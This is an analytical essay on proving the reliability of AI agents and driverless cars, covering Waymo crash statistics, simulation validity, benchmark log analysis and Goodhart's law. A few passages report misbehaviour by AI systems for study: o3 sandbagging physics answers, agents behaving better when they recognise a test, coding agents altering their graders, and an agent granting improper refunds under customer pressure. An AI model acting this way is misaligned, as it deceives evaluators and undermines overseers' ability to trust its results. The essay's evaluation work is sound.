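*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. The table supports this, but a company that needs only 214,000 sessions was 94% confident before it started that its system met a limit ten times stricter than the one it wants to claim.

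The stricter limit is essential. If the engineers are 80% confident only that the agent meets the claim, then b equals c and the formula gives 80% however many clean sessions follow. This is because a sceptic can always suppose that the rate is either exactly at the limit or slightly above it, and nobody could tell from any record which is true.

The prior also can't rest on the record that it will later be combined with. If engineers are 90% confident because the agent has run cleanly since January, updating on those sessions would count the same evidence twice. A single failure on record also reduces the confidence to zero, because the most pessimistic prior places the probability θ at a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. The company then has to assume a minimum for the true failure rate and defend that assumption.

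For an AI agent, the hardest part is justifying θ. Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence that even established software development methods reliably produce very dependable products. A company that rents a language model knows even less about how the vendor built it. The company may have good reason to be 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but that doesn't support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

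### What Waymo's record has settled

Driverless cars show how much a long record can establish. When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. The project later became Waymo, which now runs taxis without a driver. A 2024 study of 7.1 million of Waymo's driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers have over the same distance, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

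The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction, 96%, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Waymo (2026) published newer figures in June, covering 220 million miles through March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. EVwire reports this as 45 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 48 for human drivers over the same distance. The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The ranges below treat the human benchmark as exact and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

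| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes and has the widest range. Even so, the bottom of that range is far from zero, because an average driver would have been expected to have 48 such crashes.

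The expected number of deaths is much smaller. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 in 220 million miles. They would drive that distance without causing a death 9% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would miss the usual 95% standard. Waymo has since passed 270 million miles, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but its record is not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle.

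Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault in its comparisons. If the same rule applies here, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo could cover the difference in under a year if no one else died. But the national rate includes motorways and country roads, so a fair test needs a death rate for the roads where Waymo drives.

Smaller parts of the record provide weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for Atlanta, where Waymo had no serious crashes over a distance in which a typical driver would average about 1.2. A typical driver would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time.

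The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo figure comes from 64 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. With 64 crashes, random variation alone would put Waymo's rate between about 1.0 and 1.6.

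A larger uncertainty is which crashes to count. IIHS estimates that human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even minor scrapes by driverless cars. The researchers therefore kept only the 22% of 736 incidents, involving several companies, that they judged the police would probably have heard about. US rules require companies to report crashes but generally not mileage. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

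Newer cars probably explain little of Waymo's advantage over the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Waymo collected most of these miles after it began carrying passengers, so its record is consistent with the 1993 papers and with Kalra and Paddock, who argued that companies couldn't prove safety by test-driving before release. A company that wants to collect the same kind of evidence about an AI agent has to let the agent act before that evidence exists.

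### Where AI agents strain the assumptions

An agent's 10,000 sessions may include thousands of nearly identical requests, so they may not be independent trials. If all the requests were identical, the sessions would amount to one trial repeated 10,000 times. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to runs that may not be independent. They found that, without enough initial confidence, a growing record of successes eventually reduces confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a clean one.

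Suppose, in a simplified example, that an agent completes 100,000 sessions without a failure. If the sessions were independent and the agent fails once in 100,000 sessions, the chance of that record was 37%. If every session repeated the same task and the agent always fails on 1% of tasks, the chance was 99%. The clean record favours the second explanation by almost three to one, although that agent would do much worse on other work. A few scattered failures would have ruled out the second explanation.

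The record itself can't show how strongly failures cluster if it contains none. Someone has to look at how varied the tasks were.

The bound on the failure rate applies only while the agent's mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose 9,900 of the agent's 10,000 clean sessions changed a delivery date and 100 cancelled an order. By the rule of three, the failure rate for cancellations alone could be as high as 3%. If cancellations later make up half of the agent's work, the overall rate could be as high as about 1.5%, fifty times the original bound of 0.03%.

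Waymo faces the same limit. Quartz (2026) notes that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to the Phoenix article, federal data showed no Waymo incidents there related to freeway construction, so a clean crash record did not mean the cars were ready for those sites.

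The failure rate p describes ordinary requests, but an attacker chooses requests that make the agent fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fault like that would hardly affect a reliability estimate, but an attacker who found it could trigger it every day. Ten million sessions with honest suppliers and no incidents therefore put no upper bound on how often a malicious email would succeed.

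**Every failure noticed.** A serious car crash is hard to overlook, but an email with the wrong date may cause a problem that nobody traces back to the agent, and some agent failures in 2026 went unnoticed at first. If people notice only a share s of failures, the bound becomes

3 / (n × s).

The reviewers in the earlier example caught one in five planted errors. If they find nothing in 10,000 sessions, the bound is 15 in 10,000 instead of 3. If the detection rate might be close to zero, the clean record sets no useful bound.

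### What survives a model update

The rule also assumes that the n sessions all tested the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Suppose the vendor replaces the agent's model after the 10,000 clean sessions and the new version then completes another 500. The bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, if only the sessions since the update count, and about 0.03% if all 10,500 do. Anyone who reports the lower figure is assuming that the update changed nothing that affects the incident rate.

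The strict rule is hard to apply. If Waymo released new software every two months, each version would drive about 35 million miles. That would be plenty for comparing injury crashes, but at the national rate human drivers would cause only about 0.4 deaths over the same distance. One version's record would be too short to show that it causes fewer deaths, so any such claim has to combine versions.

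Littlewood and Strigini explain that combining them is risky because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is hard to say how much of an old record applies to a new product. A customer who rents a language model may not even know what changed.

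A company could instead rely on its history of updates. If it starts from ignorance and n updates in a row have succeeded, a standard formula puts the chance that the next one will succeed at

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After eight good updates, this gives 90%. The old version's record can then serve as a prior for the new version. Suppose the old version completed 300,000 clean sessions, enough for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 100,000. If the update has an independent 90% chance of having done no harm, the company can be about 86% confident that the new version meets the same bound. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the company then needs about 13,000 clean sessions to support a claim that the new version's failure rate is below one in 10,000, compared with 30,000 without the old record.

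That saving is real, but the company needs separate evidence for the 90%. It can count an earlier update as harmless only if it ran that version long enough to notice whether the update had made it worse. Running eight updates for 500 sessions each can't show that none of them raised the failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The formula also treats the next update as typical of the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the first eight adjusted the instructions and the ninth replaces the model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites recent work co-written by Strigini on predicting reliability after a change. That work also depends on prior confidence, here that the software is free of faults.

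In other branches of engineering, designers build trust by changing one part at a time and using each version long enough to collect a record. Littlewood and Strigini think this can work for software only if the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Retraining a language model doesn't meet that condition, because it can alter the agent's behaviour on any kind of request. Evidence about small, separate components is easier to carry over from one version of a system to the next.

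Suppose the company adds a simple program that compares the date in each draft with the delivery schedule and blocks any mismatch. In a test with 900 wrong dates, it blocks them all, so the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1 in 300. If the agent writes wrong dates in at most 3 of 10,000 drafts, and the agent and the program fail independently, wrong dates will reach suppliers in at most about one email in a million. The company would have needed 3 million clean sessions to show that the agent alone had an error rate this low. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in UK nuclear guidance, which never allows a claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower failure rate must add separate protection.

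The assumption that the agent and the checking program fail independently is again weak. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. An ambiguous entry in the delivery schedule could mislead both the agent and the checking program.

When the vendor replaces the model, the 900 tests of the checking program remain valid because that program hasn't changed, but the 10,000 sessions do not carry over in the same way because they measured the agent's error rate with the old model. The new model may also make a different kind of mistake, such as sending the right date to the wrong supplier, which the program would let through.

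## Can simulation results stand in for operating evidence?

When the vendor replaces the agent's model, the company can test the new version on simulated suppliers before letting it write to real ones. A simulation imitates the surroundings where a system will work. Here it might include a copy of the order database, a mail server that delivers nothing, and a second language model that plays the suppliers. The new model would have no operating record yet, but the company could run 10,000 simulated sessions overnight.

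Simulation also covers cases that a company can't or shouldn't wait for, such as a hijacked supplier account that asks for confidential files. Testers can repeat one case a hundred times, or run it with and without the approval step to see what the step prevents. They know the correct answer to every case because they wrote the delivery schedule that the email has to match. But the results describe simulated suppliers, and someone still has to show that real ones are similar enough.

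### Exposure and failure

The failure rate in real use depends on which situations occur and how the agent copes with each:

failure rate = Σ P(s) × P(failure | s),

where P(s) is the share of sessions in which situation s occurs, also called exposure, and P(failure | s) is the share of those sessions in which the agent fails. Suppose the email agent meets three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 sessions |
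|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 98.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Ambiguous entry in the schedule | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Hostile email | 0.1% | 20% | 2 |
| All | 100% | 0.03% | 3 |

Simulation is an efficient way to estimate the failure rates. With 500 simulated hostile emails, the company could estimate the 20% failure rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. It would need half a million real sessions to encounter that many hostile emails. But simulation can't show how common hostile emails are in real sessions, because the testers decide how many to write. If they make up 1% of real sessions instead of 0.1%, the agent will fail in 21 of every 10,000 sessions, even though every failure rate in the simulation was correct.

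The company can estimate some shares from telemetry, for example by counting how often the schedule contains two dates for one order. The share of hostile emails is harder to estimate, because attackers will send more if the emails work.

A simulation's failure rates can also be wrong. A simulated attacker may give up after one refusal when a real one would try ten different stories.

A simulation may also leave out a situation altogether. Suppose that in 0.5% of real sessions, the supplier's own AI agent answers the email, and the company's agent mishandles one in ten of these exchanges. That adds 5 failures per 10,000 sessions, more than all the simulated situations combined. The simulated total includes none of these failures, and simulating more sessions won't add them.

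### How engineers decide whether to believe a simulator

Spacecraft engineers often have to rely on simulation because they can't test a landing on Mars beforehand. NASA's current standard for models and simulations (2024) distinguishes verification, which determines whether a simulation does what its designers specified, from validation, which determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A simulated mail server could pass verification even if the simulated suppliers behave unlike any the company has dealt with.

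Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with a referent. The best referent is the real system, but NASA also accepts a similar system or a more detailed simulation. The domain of validation is the range of inputs for which the results agree well with the referent. A simulation will usually produce results for inputs outside that range, so the standard requires a record of where the range ends and which uses are permissible. Engineers must also assess where the data came from, how they verified and validated the simulation, what reviewers found, and how well they managed its development.

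Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes a scale from level 0, for insufficient evidence, to level 4, which for validation means that all outputs compare favourably with data from the real system. In slides on the standard's first edition, NASA (2010) cautioned that such a scale assesses the results and the rigour of the process that produced them, not credibility itself. Good results and a rigorous process are reasons to believe a simulation, but they don't guarantee that it is right.

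For the email agent, validation would mean comparing failure rates in simulated and real sessions of the same kind. Comparing only the totals isn't enough. Suppose a faulty simulator puts the failure rate at 3% for ambiguous entries and zero for hostile emails, and predicts 3 failures in 10,000 sessions, the same number that actually occur. If hostile emails then rise to 1% of sessions, the simulator will still predict 3 failures, but the real number will rise to 21.

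The real sessions must also not have been used to build the simulator. If the company adjusts its simulated suppliers until they reproduce the failures from March, it needs sessions from April to test whether the simulator predicts anything. The company has to check again whenever the agent's tools or mix of suppliers change.

Collecting enough real cases is the hard part. In 100,000 real sessions, the company would see about 1,000 ambiguous entries and 100 hostile emails. If the agent failed on 10 of the ambiguous entries, its true failure rate on them could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it failed on 20 of the hostile emails, the range would be roughly 12% to 28%, assuming someone noticed every successful attack. A company most wants simulation for situations it has rarely or never seen, where it has the least data to check the simulator against.

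Regulators of driverless cars treat simulation as one part of a larger body of evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers' virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed companion regulation that combines virtual tests with tests on tracks and real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go into use. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Monitoring gives regulators a chance to discover simulator errors that more simulated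 miles would not reveal.

### Simulated tests of governance

Most simulated tests measure whether a system completes its task. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, instead ask whether a robot stays within its limits while doing so. Their benchmark defines seven dimensions:

- whether the robot uses only the capabilities it has permission to use;
- whether it still obeys its limits when sensors or connections degrade;
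- whether it recovers safely from failures;
- whether its rules still work in a new setting;
- whether it copes with software upgrades;
- whether it responds to human intervention;
- whether it leaves a complete audit trail.

Qin and colleagues used simulated homes to compare four planners, the programs that choose a robot's next action. The experiment had 125 scenarios, 25 for each of five types of disturbance. In one type, a supervisor orders the robot to stop or change its task. The researchers combined the results into a governance score between 0 and 1.

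| Planner | Tasks completed | Unauthorised actions in the permission tests | Human overrides noticed | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only to complete the task | 89.6% | 34.1% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Writes its own control code | 88.0% | 34.1% | 56% | 0.64 |
| Chooses actions it rates as feasible | 89.6% | 4.7% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Has a governance filter | 69.6% | 0% | 100% | 0.94 |

The three planners without a filter look almost the same if we compare only completed tasks. In the override scenarios, the two planners that never noticed a human order completed every task, while the planner with the filter completed 52%. A success rate based on completed tasks is therefore higher for a robot that ignores people.

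The high score of the planner with the filter is less informative, because the benchmark largely scores what the filter does, which is to check permissions, software versions and changes in operating conditions, and to keep a log. Qin and colleagues added two planners modelled on published designs to answer the objection that this test is circular, but both were simplified imitations. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of changes in operating conditions that the code-writing planner detects, 40% in one place and 88% in another.

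The planner that rates feasibility shows why a good result may not transfer. It took few unauthorised actions because it gave low ratings to actions outside its training, which often happened to be the restricted ones. In a home that restricts something the robot does well, the planner could rate the restricted action highly and take it.

Averaging also inflates the weaker planners' scores. All four planners scored almost 1 on recovery, including the one that retried after every failure, because the scenarios hardly tested recovery. Recovery makes up a quarter of the overall score, so it contributes 0.25 of the 0.58 scored by the planner designed only to finish the task.

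The experiment did not test whether rules that work in simulation still work in deployment. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high governance score predicts fewer incidents, and propose comparing scores with later incident rates and audit findings.

Qin and colleagues also separate operational governance, meaning how a system behaves under controlled disturbances, from institutional governance, meaning whether an organisation has the processes to deploy it responsibly. The benchmark measures only operational governance. A robot could obey every stop command in the simulation and then be deployed in a warehouse where nobody is responsible for giving one. They add that institutional measures alone can't make a system governable if it fails the operational tests. I think this is too strong, since an organisation could lock cabinets or keep the robot in an empty room.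 But such measures work by limiting what the robot can reach, so they would have to be stricter for a robot that ignores orders.

### Certifying an agent before deployment

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose that companies use simulation to decide whether an agent may start work. Software uses an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures, to define what the agent may do and to generate test scenarios. The agent then receives a signed certificate with one of three verdicts. "Approved" requires passing at least 95% of scenarios, "Conditional" means that a person must review the agent first, and "Rejected" applies below 80%. Any change to the agent's code, model or ontology invalidates the certificate, which is sensible because an old record proves little about a new version.

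The pilot study tested only the scenarios, not the certificates. A language model used four methods to generate 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each for agents in finance, insurance, healthcare and banking. Tuan and Sanyal checked how many of 125 legal requirements each method covered. The ontology method covered 48.3% on average, compared with 33.1% for a method that combines invented user types with scenario types. Its leads over a plain prompt (41%) and over prompts with text excerpts from the ontology (45%) were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With two other language models, the ontology suites covered 40% and 30%.

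The proposal requires a suite to cover at least 95% of the applicable rules before a certificate counts, and these suites fall far short of that. The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong reporting threshold. The ontology suites exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, although the ranking is uncertain with so few faults.

A test that misses 60% of faults provides only weak evidence. Suppose that 20% of agents have a fault of this kind, and that sound agents always pass. After a pass, the chance that an agent is faulty falls from 20% to

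0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%.

Even this assumes that an agent is rejected once a fault is exposed. But an agent that fails one scenario in 30 still passes 96.7% of them, which is enough for "Approved".

A pass rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. In a suite with equal numbers of routine, ambiguous and hostile cases, the email agent in the earlier table would fail 7% on average and be rated "Conditional". Another agent that fails 3% of routine cases and no others would pass 99% of the suite and be rated "Approved". In real use, the approved agent would fail about 297 times in 10,000 sessions and the conditional one 3 times. Testers may be right to include many hostile cases, because a leaked file does more harm than a wrong date, but the pass rate then doesn't predict everyday reliability.

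Tuan and Sanyal disclose most of these limits. They describe the thresholds as illustrative and not yet calibrated against real incidents, and they present the mechanism for blocking a rejected agent as a proposed design. The same language model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main study, and one author designed both the ontology and the legal checklist. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. No one has yet tested whether certified agents cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones.

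The paper gives one example of what simulation can catch. An agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank ran in shadow mode, processing cases without its decisions taking effect, and missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation then showed that the cause was a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test suite with accented names could find that fault before the agent screened any customers.

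### Reading the log behind a score

A simulated test produces its own telemetry, and its score needs the same scrutiny as a dashboard figure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how far off a score can be. The paper examines 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent must talk to simulated airline customers, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow a policy document.

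The study measured pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to solve in all of five attempts. An agent that usually solves each task can still score low. The 13 models averaged 20.8%.

The logs showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the other 25 tasks, the average pass^5 was 40.0%, so the published test measured only about half of what the agents could reliably do. Kirgis and colleagues call this under-elicitation of nearly 50%. This average and the one for all 50 tasks imply a score of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so agents almost never passed them consistently.

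Part of this jump comes from how the researchers searched. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. But they didn't discard tasks just for being hard. Two AI judges read each log without seeing the grade, and the researchers then checked the results by hand. Another team had independently found many of the same errors.

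Other flaws raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which coding agents copied a fix from the project's history or altered the software that graded them. An outcome score counts a copied fix as a success, but in a real project nobody has written the fix yet, so the agent can't copy it.

Logs can also show failures that the main score leaves out. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the overall score does not reflect this difference, which would be large for an airline with many insistent customers.

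Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. One objection to using AI judges is that they bring back the measurement problems that log analysis was supposed to solve. Spotting a particular behaviour in a log is plausibly easier than carrying out the task, but someone still has to measure the judge's error rates. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's labels with human ones on logs that nobody used to write the judge's instructions.

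### When an agent recognises the test

The failure-rate formula assumes that the agent behaves the same way in simulation as in real operation. A language model may detect signs that it is in a test, such as suppliers with placeholder names or a database with only twelve orders. AI developers and independent evaluators have reported finding statements in models' reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the test, so a rate from one evaluation doesn't apply to another.

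A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower as a result. In one example from Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Judged by score alone, that run would look the same as one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

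For governance, the greater worry is an agent that follows the rules more carefully during tests. Suppose the email agent recognises 90% of simulated hostile emails as tests and handles all of those correctly, but fails on 20% of the rest. Its measured failure rate will be 2%. If it doesn't mistake any real attacks for tests, it will fail on 20% of them. Running ten times as many simulated attacks would make the 2% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

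Testers can search the logs for remarks about being tested and compare behaviour in runs with and without them. A difference would be a warning sign. Finding no remarks is weaker evidence, because a model may respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them, and the log may not contain its full reasoning.

Testers can make a simulation harder to tell from real work by replaying real requests with the original order data. Shadow mode goes further, because the agent handles live requests but its actions have no effect. However, it brings back the shortage of rare cases, and it can't show how a supplier would have answered an email that the agent never sent.

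### Claims that simulation can support by itself

A simulation can show that a failure is possible. If a company's AI agent sends a confidential file to a simulated attacker, and the log shows that the agent ran with the same model, tools and controls as in production, then the company knows that its defences can fail. It doesn't need to know how common such attacks are before fixing the problem. But if 10,000 simulated attacks produce no leaks, that is evidence only about attacks like those the testers thought of.

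Simulated tests are also strong evidence about simple, fixed software. The program that compares the date in a draft with the delivery schedule receives the same two dates in a test as in real use, so it gives the same result. If a test uses the production configuration, the company can also establish that a stop command reaches the agent within two seconds or that a cut in the agent's permissions takes effect.

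When a company compares two versions of a model in simulation, a worse score for the new one is a stronger reason to delay the update than a better score is to release it. If the new model fails on 40 of 1,000 simulated cases and the old one failed on 10 of the same 1,000, the company has good reason to delay, even if neither failure rate matches the rate in real use. A better score may only mean that the vendor tuned the new model to similar tests, or that the model is better at recognising tests.

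Simulation results mostly cannot support claims about how people will behave. Reviewers who know they are in a drill will probably read more carefully than they do late on a Friday with 200 drafts in the queue. A simulation also cannot show whether a manager would act on an alert that makes an important customer wait.

Simulation can't establish how often the agent will fail in real use, but it can produce a forecast. The company could combine simulated failure rates with exposure shares from its telemetry and record, before launch, that it expects 3 failures in the first 10,000 sessions. If the forecast is right and failures are independent, the chance of 12 or more failures is less than 1 in 10,000, so 12 failures would be strong evidence that the simulator, the exposure shares or both were wrong.

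## What happens to a signal once someone is judged by it?

Suppose the company that runs the email agent starts paying a bonus to managers whose teams record few incidents. The incident count was already an imperfect sign of how well the teams controlled the agent, and now the managers have a reason to lower the count itself.

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975, in writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is known as Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns social indicators such as exam results. He argued that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law is more worrying for a company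 that ties bonuses to incident counts. If managers hide incidents, the count becomes useless, staff stop learning from the incidents, and the agent may end up under worse control than before.

### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They call what someone wants the goal (G) and the measure used in its place the metric (M).

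Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. Suppose the company plants 80 errors in the drafts of each of twenty review teams, then gives its most sensitive emails to the team that catches the most. In the simplest model,

M = G + noise,

so the team with the best score is probably both good and lucky. With 80 planted errors, luck typically shifts a score by about five percentage points. If true skill varies by about as much around an average of 70%, a team that scores 84% has an expected true catch rate of 70 + ½ × (84 − 70) = 77%. Choosing that team is still sensible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it, as the calculation just did.

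Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which they observed it. The company's investigators may have found more real problems when alerts rose from 10 to 50 a day, so a manager sets the software to raise 2,000. The investigators can't read that many, so they find fewer problems than before. This is harder to foresee than bad luck in a test, because the old data don't show where the relationship stops holding.

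Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Reviewers who write long comments may catch more errors because careful people do both. If the company demands fifty words on every draft, it gets longer comments without making the reviewers more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and a model trained to score well on it will write longer answers that are no better.

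Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with other goals. If the company pays staff for each policy violation they find in the agent's work, some may send the agent requests that provoke violations. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such schemes to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Only the adversarial kind requires a person or system that works against the measure. A company whose staff are all honest can still pick a team that was merely lucky, give its investigators more alerts than they can handle, and collect thousands of pointless comments.

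If someone games the figures, it matters who, because each party controls something different. The company decides what outsiders see, its staff enter and classify the data, and the AI system produces the behaviour that the tests measure.

### Companies: Volkswagen and Cruise

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

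The laboratory instruments were accurate, so more laboratory tests would only have produced further reassuring results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens they tested emitted 5 to 35 times the US limit, depending on the car and route. Anyone who relies on a test that the tested party can recognise also needs at least some measurements taken where the system is actually used.

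Cruise, the driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, misled its regulator by omitting from a report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

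At the time, companies had to report such crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day, with a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company filed reports on 3 and 11 October that did not mention the dragging, and first described it in a report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging all along.

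On the day of the first report, Cruise also gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. Cruise employees tried to play it in a video call that morning, but the part with the dragging failed to play, and the employees didn't mention it in their spoken summary. An official who watched the whole video could have spotted the omission, but anyone who compiled statistics from the written reports would have recorded a less serious event. Handing over raw telemetry doesn't make up for a misleading summary if most people read only the summary.

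Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors can pursue the criminal charge if the company breaks the terms. The wider consequences were much greater. Fortune (2024) reports that California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, and that the company removed much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The crash itself probably caused part of this, so these consequences don't show the effect of the omission alone.

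When Cruise reviewed its other crash reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA also required Cruise to report, every 90 days, the metrics and thresholds it used to judge its own safety. That gave the regulator more signals, although Cruise still calculated them.

### Ambulance targets in England

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines what happened when the British government began to judge English health services by numerical targets. A target set in 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. From 2002–03 the target counted towards a published "star rating", and managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and dismissal. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported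 nearly 70%.

An official inspectorate then found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times just above the limit to times just below it.

Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, putting anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls in that category. Some of this may have been honest confusion over a vague definition, but the definition also left plenty of room for gaming. Suppose a service reaches 700 of 1,000 life-threatening calls in time, or 70%. If it moves 70 of the 300 late calls into a less urgent category, it can report 700 out of 930, or 75%, although no ambulance arrived sooner. A company could do the same by recording its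 agent's minor leaks as "service requests".

A measure can also do harm even when every entry is accurate. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood list four situations in which a service reports that it met a target. The service may be good in every respect. It may be good at what the target measures and unacceptably bad at everything else. It may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. An official who sees only the report can't tell which of these happened, and nobody systematically audited the data. The evidence of gaming came mostly from scattered inquiries and anecdotes, so Bevan and Hood could not say how common it was. The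 studies they cite found it in 7 to 33% of the organisations examined.

### Why an incident count punishes honest reporting

The number of incidents on record is a product:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported.

Suppose one of the email company's teams has 10 incidents in a year and reports 9, while another has 30 and reports 6. The second manager gets the bonus because that team reported fewer incidents. The scheme would reward the first manager equally for preventing incidents, which is slow and expensive, or for discouraging staff from reporting them, which costs nothing.

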